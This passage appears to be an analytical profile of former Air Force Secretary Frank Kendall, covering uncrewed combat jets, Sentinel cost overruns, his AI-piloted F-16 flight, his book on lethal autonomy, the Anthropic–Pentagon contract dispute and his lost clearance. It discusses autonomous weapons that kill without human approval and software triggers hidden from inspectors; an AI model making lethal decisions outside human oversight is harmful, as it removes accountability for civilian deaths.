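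In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to build the first version. Anduril was a young firm that had never built a fighter, and General Atomics made the Predator and Reaper drones. In May 2024 Kendall flew in an AI-piloted F-16. The General Atomics jet first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's at the end of October. The Air Force planned to decide on production in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

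The first version is weaker on range, which was also part of Kendall's formula. Jets that accompany fighters need airfields within reach of the fighting, and China can hit those airfields. Kendall also conceded that the Air Force had not yet worked out how a pilot would command the formation. He expected crewed fighters to control the uncrewed jets for a long time, because a nearby aircraft can keep a reliable link with them when more distant controllers may not.

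### The paused fighter and the F-47

The Air Force had meanwhile designed a crewed fighter to replace the F-22 under the Next Generation Air Dominance program. Kendall had been running tactical warfare programs when the F-22 entered full development, and the experimental aircraft he started in 2015 had proved the technology for the new fighter. In 2024, when the Air Force was about to commit to final design and production, Kendall paused to reconsider the program.

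Cost was one reason. The fighter needed more than $20 billion of further development, and each aircraft would cost several times as much as an F-35. Kendall did not see how the Air Force could afford more than a small number. Then some senior Air Force operators told him they were no longer sure it was the right design. The fighter also had to operate from the exposed Pacific airfields.

He spent three or four months on a review and brought in several former chiefs of staff. Most of the group saw value in going ahead, partly to keep fighter manufacturers in business, but thought the Air Force should fund other things first. The review left several options:

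- Build the F-22 replacement as designed.
- Design a cheaper, multi-role fighter, meant from the start to direct uncrewed jets.
- Rely more on long-range strike, which Kendall thought made sense in any case.
- Keep buying F-35s, concentrate on uncrewed jets and build no new crewed fighter.

He was not ready to accept the last option, though he thought his successors could consider it. He also said the pilot's place in Air Force culture made the question very hard for the service to judge.

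After the November 2024 election, Kendall left the choice to the incoming administration, because it would have to pay for the aircraft and live with the result. This was reasonable for a commitment of that size, but it meant that his term ended with the central question of his third imperative unsettled.

On March 21, 2025, President Trump announced that Boeing would build the fighter as the F-47. The Air Force has since said it plans to buy at least 185. Kendall had told the CSIS audience that the decision rested on whether this was the right aircraft and whether the budget could cover it along with everything else the Air Force needed. The new administration decided it was the right aircraft, but whether the Air Force can afford it depends on budgets for years to come, and Sentinel is one of the programs competing for the money.

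### Sentinel

Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, an intercontinental ballistic missile that entered service in 1970. The Sentinel missile has caused less trouble than its silos, launch centers and cables. In November 2023 Kendall said the program was "struggling" and was probably, in some ways, the biggest thing the Air Force had ever taken on.

On January 18, 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the Sentinel missile program had exceeded the legal limit on cost growth, as the GPS ground system OCX had in 2016. The limit is a unit cost 25 percent above the baseline. To save the program, a senior official had to certify that it was essential and that no cheaper alternative would work. The first estimate of the overrun was 37 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%*. In July the Department of Defense put the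 cost at $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the September 2020 estimate, and expected a delay of several years. That figure assumed a simplified design, and the original plan would have cost $160 billion, according to Liang (2024) in *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*.

William LaPlante, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, decided to continue the program, but he withdrew its approval for full development and told the Air Force to restructure it. Melissa Dalton, the Under Secretary of the Air Force, spoke for the service in the announcement. Kendall had recused himself and could not make any decisions about the program.

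As Under Secretary for Acquisition, he had approved the program's first stage in August 2016 with a baseline of $85 billion, compared with the Air Force's estimate of $62.3 billion. But $85 billion was the low end of the independent estimate, according to Reif (2016) in *Price Tag Rising for Planned ICBMs*, and the high end could top $140 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Replacement Cost Revealed*. These figures include expected inflation, while the 2024 figure of $140.9 billion is in 2020 dollars. Liang estimates that the 2024 figure would be about $202 billion with inflation included, more than double Kendall's baseline and well above $140 billion.

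Kendall warned in his 2016 decision that the missile's cost was very uncertain, because the country had not built one like it for decades. Given that uncertainty, he should have picked a number nearer the middle of the range. The Pentagon made the larger mistake in September 2020, while Kendall was out of government, when it approved full development. Officials later admitted that they had not properly understood the work on the ground then, and the ground systems account for most of the cost growth.

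Critics doubted that the country needed a new missile yet. A 2014 RAND Corporation study had found that one would cost almost two or even three times as much as gradually modernizing the Minuteman III. In 2024 Warren and Representative John Garamendi asked the Pentagon to estimate the cost of extending the old missile's life to 2030, 2040 or 2050. LaPlante's review rejected an extension to 2070 but did not consider those shorter ones. Because of the delays, the Air Force may have to operate Minuteman IIIs through 2050 anyway, 14 years longer than planned, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026).

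Kendall's successors changed the plan again. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to dig 450 new silos instead of refurbishing the old ones, and it may have to buy land for 120 of them (Hadley 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). In February 2026 GAO reported that the first flight had slipped about four years, to March 2028. The same month, the Air Force promised a launch from a test pad in 2027 and a first operational capability in the early 2030s (U.S. Air Force 2026, *Delivering deterrence*). New cost figures were not ready when Aviation Week published *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. On December 5, 2026, Wolfe reported that the Pentagon was close to approving full development for a second time (*As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*).

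### The 2024 reorganization

The imperatives mostly concerned the people who choose and buy equipment. In February 2024 Kendall and the service chiefs announced 24 further decisions, called "reoptimizing for great power competition", that affected everyone else. For two decades the Air Force had filled its posts in the Middle East with small groups from many bases. It now wanted whole wings, its main operating units, to train and go to war together. It planned much larger exercises and brought back warrant officers for cyber and computer work. Warrant officers are technical specialists who do not have to move into general command. A new Integrated Capabilities Command would draw up requirements for the whole Air Force, a job previously done by the separate commands for fighters, bombers, transport and so on.

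Kendall met the responsible officials every month to check their progress. He said much of the Pentagon's work gets done the day before a meeting with the boss, and that a boss who waits six months for a briefing may find that people have done something else entirely. In January 2025 he estimated that the changes were about 80 percent complete.

One serious argument against the new command was that the people who fly bombers know best what is wrong with them, and a central staff could lose touch with such details. It could also become one more office that had to agree before anything happened. The argument for it was that each existing command had naturally asked for a better version of what it already flew, and nobody below the top of the service had to choose among those requests. Kendall had made the same complaint about the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, where each service protected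 its own programs.

Not all of the 80 percent lasted. Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, paused the reorganization in February 2025. That October, under Kendall's successor, Troy Meink, the Air Force abandoned the Integrated Capabilities Command and gave its work to headquarters planners. It also dropped a plan to turn its training command into a broader Airman Development Command. It kept the warrant officers, and it held a very large Pacific exercise in the summer of 2025. The changes that units could see and use lasted better than the new headquarters, which fits Kendall's view that a service drops what it never wanted once the appointee behind it leaves.

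Hegseth also made a change that Kendall had not proposed, putting the F-47, the B-21 and Sentinel under one general who reports to the deputy defense secretary, outside the Air Force's usual management. An expert quoted in Defense One's *Most of the Air Force’s biggest programs will now be overseen by* (2025) thought this centralization conflicted with the Pentagon's stated approach to buying weapons. The change gives the Secretary of the Air Force less control over the service's most expensive programs, though Kendall's recusal had already kept him out of two of the three.

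### The Air Force and Space Force in 2050

Kendall's last major work in office was a report to Congress on what the Air Force and Space Force should look like in 2050. He had suggested it to Senator Jack Reed, a West Point classmate who then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Reed wrote the requirement into law. Congress asked for a schedule of aircraft and units over 25 years. Kendall thought nobody could predict that accurately, so he described the general shape of the force instead. He dropped the idea of a committee and wrote the report himself, with comments from the service chiefs and a few others.

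The Space Force changes most in Kendall's report. He compared its present form to a merchant marine and said it had to become a navy. China uses satellites to find American ships, airfields and supply depots, and its long-range missiles depend on that information. If the United States cannot cut off that information, he argued, every other part of the military is in danger. The report calls for weapons on the ground and in orbit that can disable satellites. A New York Times headline described space weaponry as his legacy. The headline fairly reflected the report's recommendations, but Kendall called it a little inaccurate and said the subject was not on his own list of achievements.

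Kendall wanted to shift the Air Force's balance from short-range fighters toward bombers, build B-21s at a higher rate, and perhaps add another long-range aircraft later. Tankers and transports would need new designs, because missiles can now reach them far behind the front. Uncrewed jets would become a much bigger part of the force.

He expected machines to make many combat decisions by then, under human supervision, because fractions of a second already matter in air combat. He did not think this idea was new. The console of his Hawk missile battery in 1975 had a switch that would have let the system shoot down aircraft on its own, though his unit never used it. He said that keeping such systems both competitive and consistent with American values was still an unsolved problem.

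All of this depended on much more money, and Kendall did not know whether the next administration would raise or cut the defense budget. His cover letter described a second future in which budgets stay tight, the services hold on to old equipment and the country keeps all its overseas commitments. He thought some forces in the Middle East and elsewhere stayed there mainly out of habit, and he doubted that looking for waste would save much, since somebody in Congress defends nearly every item. He gave the example of the C-130 transport, which he said the Air Force kept having to buy even though it had enough.

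## The AI-piloted flight, the book on autonomous weapons and the lost clearance, 2024–2026

Kendall was buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which would depend on software that could fly a jet in combat, and he wanted to see such software at work. On May 2, 2024, he flew over Edwards Air Force Base in California in the front seat of an F-16 piloted by AI. Two years later, he still cited the flight when he argued that machines should sometimes decide whom to kill.

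### How the X-62A works

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has used in experiments for more than 30 years. Its computers could already make it handle like other aircraft. An upgrade finished in 2022 let engineers load AI programs, called agents, that work the stick, rudder and throttle as a pilot would.

The agents came from Air Combat Evolution, a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency program. They learned by trial and error in billions of simulations that rewarded good moves and penalized bad ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Early agents won all five simulated fights against human pilots, but their training did not stop them from making maneuvers that would break a real aircraft. Engineers added limits on such maneuvers before the first flights in December 2022.

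The military had long kept machine learning out of flight controls because it was risky and nobody could control it independently. The X-62A carries safety pilots who can switch the AI agent off at any moment (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Over two weeks in September 2023, the aircraft fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the safety pilots never had to take over. Officials would not tell Defense News (2024) how often the AI had won, and said the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely.

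### Kendall's flight

Kendall's own flight lasted about an hour. A safety pilot sat behind him, and a button on Kendall's stick handed the aircraft to the software. They flew ten or a dozen set-ups, using three versions of the software, against an F-16 whose pilot had two or three thousand flying hours, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024). Each side tried to reach a position from which it could use a short-range missile or a gun, but neither fired live rounds.

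Copp (2024) reported from the base, in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, that the two jets came within 1,000 feet of each other at more than 550 miles an hour. Hatch and Kozaitis wrote in the Air Force's account, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, that in several of the runs neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

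After landing, Kendall said it was "a security risk not to have" the technology. He told Copp he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He also said humans would always oversee the use of weapons. Six days later he called the contest "roughly an even fight" and said the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot, but that the technology was "not quite ready yet".

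By July 2026 Kendall was making a stronger claim for the AI. In remarks that Military Times reported, he said it was "already as good as our best pilots at this at least", whereas in 2024 he had described his opponent only as a very good pilot. He recalled that when the turning fight sank to the 10,000-foot floor set for safety, the AI pulled the aircraft back up and resumed the maneuver.

### What the flight could show

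The flight was good evidence that software trained in a simulator can fly a real fighter close to another aircraft without hitting it or breaking anything, but weak evidence about who would win a fight. If the AI won six of twelve fights, and the fights were independent, its true chance of beating that one pilot could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. Three agents shared the set-ups, so each had only about four fights.

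The AI also had an easier job than a pilot in combat. A fighter pilot has to work out where the enemy is from radar, infrared cameras and warning receivers, all of which an enemy tries to fool. The X-62A's agent instead received the other aircraft's data directly, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) by Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot. He notes that this data might be fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits every second. The X-62A had not faced jamming or an uncooperative opponent.

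Better sensors and missiles have gradually made fighting beyond visual range the main kind of air combat, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). Kendall acknowledged that his uncrewed jets were meant mostly for longer-range attacks. Officials said dogfighting was only a hard test problem, chosen to build trust in software that would later do other jobs.

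Kendall's remark about launching weapons went furthest beyond the evidence. The fight involved only one other aircraft, and everyone involved knew which it was. The flight therefore tested whether the AI could get into a firing position, but not whether it could tell an enemy from a friend or an airliner, which is the part of the decision that worries critics of autonomous weapons.

### *Lethal Autonomy*

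Knox Press published Kendall's *Lethal Autonomy: The Future of Warfare Whether We Like It Or Not* on July 7, 2026. Most of the book is about how to design forces for land, sea, air, space and cyberspace around autonomous weapons. It continues the unfinished work of the third offset strategy. Kendall told ChinaTalk that the United States was in a close race with China to redesign its forces this way, and that he couldn't say it was winning. He worried that China would be more willing to change its forces fundamentally, while the American services mostly added uncrewed systems to what they already had.

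Kendall argues against a ban in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt in Breaking Defense. He writes as "a humanitarian and a human rights attorney" who favors arms control treaties that are meaningful and enforceable, but he thinks a ban on lethal autonomy could not be either.

### Where to draw the line

Kendall does not see how a ban on autonomous weapons could define what it prohibits. Sorting weapons into defensive and offensive fails because an autonomous air defense system can shoot down an airliner. Sorting them by degree of autonomy fails because militaries are gradually automating target detection, judgments about enemy intent and the planning of attacks, with no obvious place to stop. A ban on arming uncrewed systems would cover cruise missiles, which no major power would give up, and leave out crewed weapons with an automatic mode, such as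 the Hawk battery he once commanded.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has since 2021 recommended rules that avoid much of this difficulty. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed within limits on what they may attack, for how long, over what area and in what situations. A ship's automatic missile defense could therefore remain in use, while a drone that hunts for people on its own would be banned.

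Hard cases would remain, since a drone that attacks trucks kills their drivers. But a law can be useful even if some cases are hard to judge. The existing laws of war forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. That standard is at least as hard to define, and Kendall relies on those laws for his own solution. His objection works better against a general ban on autonomy than against the Red Cross's narrower proposal.

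### The hidden switch

Kendall does accept one sharp boundary, between preparing an attack and pulling the trigger, but he sees a problem with enforcing it. In a modern weapon the trigger is usually a digital switch, often far from the weapon itself. A drone might find a tank and send a picture to its operator, who presses a button to approve the attack. The button only sends a message, and a few lines of software in the drone could produce the same message without the operator. Those lines could stay dormant until a war began. To find them, inspectors would need the weapon's detailed design, which no country would hand over. Even with the design, Kendall thinks, finding them would be next to impossible.

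*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, gives an unconfirmed account of drones with a "Terminator mode" that Ukrainian forces tested near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Once operators switched the mode on, the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. If the account is true, Kendall is right that lethal autonomy is "essentially with us now" and that little separates the two kinds of weapon.

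Supporters of a treaty can point to land mines. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids antipersonnel mines that go off when a person comes near or touches them, but permits similar devices that a soldier sets off by remote command. Any army could convert the legal kind in minutes with a tripwire. The treaty has no routine inspections to prevent this, yet it led most countries to destroy their stocks and stop buying mines. A treaty can change what armies buy, train with and export even when a determined army could cheat without being caught.

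The same example also supports Kendall's argument. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and several European members bordering Russia decided in 2025 to leave it. Autonomy promises a much larger military advantage than mines do, so countries would be more tempted to stay out of a ban or cheat. Even *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by ARI, an advocacy group that wants policymakers to take these weapons seriously, accepts that AI can process information at a speed and scale no human team can match.

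The diplomacy of 2026 mostly went as he expected. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In November, 98 countries supported a binding agreement at a conference in Geneva, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and the 128 participating countries agreed only to keep talking until 2028. The willing countries could still write their own treaty, as they did for mines. It would bind them and put some pressure on everyone else, but leave out the armies most likely to fight with these weapons.

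### Machines instead of soldiers

Kendall also doubts that a ban would be desirable even if it worked. People have handed many unpleasant jobs to machines, and he finds it ridiculous that they still prefer to send human beings to kill each other. He cites his late friend Bob Scales, a retired Army general, who said that a basic job of an infantryman was to walk down a trail toward the enemy and draw fire. Kendall once gathered a group of generals at the Pentagon to look for a way to end this, but they made little progress. A cheap robot could do this job instead.

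This is the most humane part of Kendall's case, and it is convincing for the soldier on the trail, but it deals less with whoever is at the other end. Human Rights Watch warned as early as 2012 that robots could make it easier for leaders to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers would die, and would leave civilians to bear more of the harm. The Red Cross objects to "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software" at all. A robot can also draw fire without being allowed to return it, so Kendall's example supports uncrewed vehicles more than lethal autonomy.

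### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Kendall would hold people responsible for what autonomous weapons do rather than ban the weapons. Designers, testers, buyers, commanders and political leaders would have a legal duty to ensure that an autonomous weapon complies with the laws of war. A named official would certify the weapon, much as officials now certify that aircraft are safe to fly. Some cases could carry strict liability, meaning a victim or prosecutor would not have to prove intent or carelessness. He also suggests a stricter limit on civilian deaths when a machine makes the decision.

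In 2015 Human Rights Watch set out the main difficulty in holding anyone responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. A drone might mistake a wedding convoy for a column of fighters and kill 30 people, even though the programmer did not intend it, the testers followed their procedures, and the commander had a certified weapon and no reason to expect the error. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor might have nobody to charge. Civil suits would also face the legal immunities that protect the American military and, often, its contractors.

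Strict liability and the named official would each close part of this gap, but governments would have to pass such laws against their own interests and then enforce them against their own people. Kendall knows from his human rights work how hard that can be. He concedes that the law of armed conflict "may not be enforced consistently" and leaves the standards for legal experts to work out. Armies have barely begun to set such standards. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard applies to a commander who approves an AI-recommended strike in under 90 seconds.

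A treaty could also impose the duties Kendall proposes. Hiebert describes a 2025 report by an international commission that called for human responsibility to be built into military AI from design through use, and for a rule that AI must never authorize a nuclear strike. Kendall makes a good case for accountability, but he does not show why countries should have to choose between it and limits on the weapons.

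### "Who to kill"

On July 16, 2026, Kendall went further at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, a think tank. When AI is "doing a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", he said, "let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*). He added, "But you got to be confident of that."

He thought the machine should start out better than a person on their best day, and that testers should verify that it does exactly what its designers intended. But his examples were easier than war. One was a rifle range with pop-up targets, where he could imagine AI being perfect. Another was a traffic stop, where he thought an "awful lot" of Americans would rather meet a robot than a police officer, because someone could program the robot never to shoot.

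Mistakes are easy to count on a test range, where somebody has already decided which targets are hostile, but in a war it may take months to learn who the dead were, if anyone ever does. If soldiers wrongly target a civilian once in every 1,000 decisions, testers would also need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error to be 95 percent confident that the software does better. Those trials would have to resemble the next war, in which the enemy will be looking for ways to fool the software. A thousand drones with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand tired soldiers are unlikely to do.

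AI might still meet Kendall's condition. If it did, insisting that humans make the decision would lead to more innocent deaths, and those who object on principle have to accept that. The practical dispute is over who gets to declare that the condition has been met. In 2024 Kendall promised that there would always be human oversight. That promise is consistent with his later statement only if oversight can mean writing and testing the rules in advance, without a person approving each attack.

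### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 this question became a contract dispute. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to control weapons with no human involved in the decision to kill. The Pentagon would accept only a requirement to use it lawfully. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, or to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from other defense contractors as well.

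Kendall criticized both sides in *What Both Anthropic and the Pentagon Get Wrong* (2026), an opinion article that the New York Times published on February 27, hours before the Pentagon's deadline. He thought Anthropic's fears were justified, but he also thought the military should be free to use what it buys within the law, without following each seller's preferences. He wanted Congress to restrict the most dangerous uses of AI, as it regulates cars and airplanes. In March he told ChinaTalk that administering such terms in every contract would be a nightmare, and that a company that expects a customer to misuse its product should not sell to that customer.

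By then the Pentagon had applied the label. Kendall called this "an abuse of power" and an attempt to destroy a company because it would not agree to a contract.

The law blog Simple Justice objected that Kendall had the history backwards, because the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's conditions when it bought Claude and now wanted to keep the product without them. The blog said the Pentagon could cancel the deal if it disliked the terms. It also called Kendall's reliance on Congress naive, since Congress had failed to regulate the internet in 30 years and would now have to restrain an administration that ignored the law.

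The point about the contract is a good one, because Kendall wrote as if Anthropic were asking for something new. But a week before his article, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein had made a stronger argument for legislation in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026). He pointed out that a company's refusal cannot bind the government, which will buy from someone else, and that only a law would survive a change of supplier or president. The Pentagon signed a replacement deal with OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic.

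Kendall also told ChinaTalk that laws and policies already prohibited both uses that Anthropic feared. He was wrong about autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. His call for Congress to act makes more sense without that claim.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, based largely on proposals by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the same bill largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill is close to Kendall's position and well short of the limit Anthropic wanted.

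### The lost clearance

In July 2026 the New York Times reported security concerns about a jet that Qatar had given the United States and that President Trump was using as Air Force One. After a $400 million refit, the jet still lacked some of the older presidential aircraft's missile defenses. The Times quoted Kendall as saying there had not been enough time for "all the normal Air Force One modifications", and that he was surprised the president had used the jet abroad.

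On August 7 the Pentagon revoked Kendall's eligibility for classified information and barred him from any sensitive position. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, alleged that Kendall had disclosed classified information about Air Force One's capabilities to a media outlet, but did not identify the outlet or the information, according to ABC News' *Pentagon revokes former Air Force secretary's access to classified information* (2026). Kendall can no longer do the kind of classified work he did for the Pentagon between his government posts.

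Kendall denied disclosing anything classified. On August 10 he said on CNN that he would sue, and that his mother had taught him to stand up to bullies (Riccardi and Toropin, 2026, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*). His published remarks about the refit concern its schedule more than any particular defense. The Pentagon might have evidence that he told reporters more, but it has not produced any. His lawyer, Mark Zaid, told Military Times that the only notice had been Parnell's social media post, without the written statement of reasons that normally lets a person respond.

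Kendall suggested that his criticism of the administration was the real cause. In July 2025 he had written in the Times that Trump used fear to suppress dissent, including in the military. He also attacked the Anthropic label, which the Pentagon applied under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

The administration had already revoked the clearances of dozens of other officials and critics. Zaid, who recovered his own clearance in January 2026 after suing, said in August that Kendall's claim would be part of a larger lawsuit with several of them. By early December 2026 there was no public report that they had filed it.
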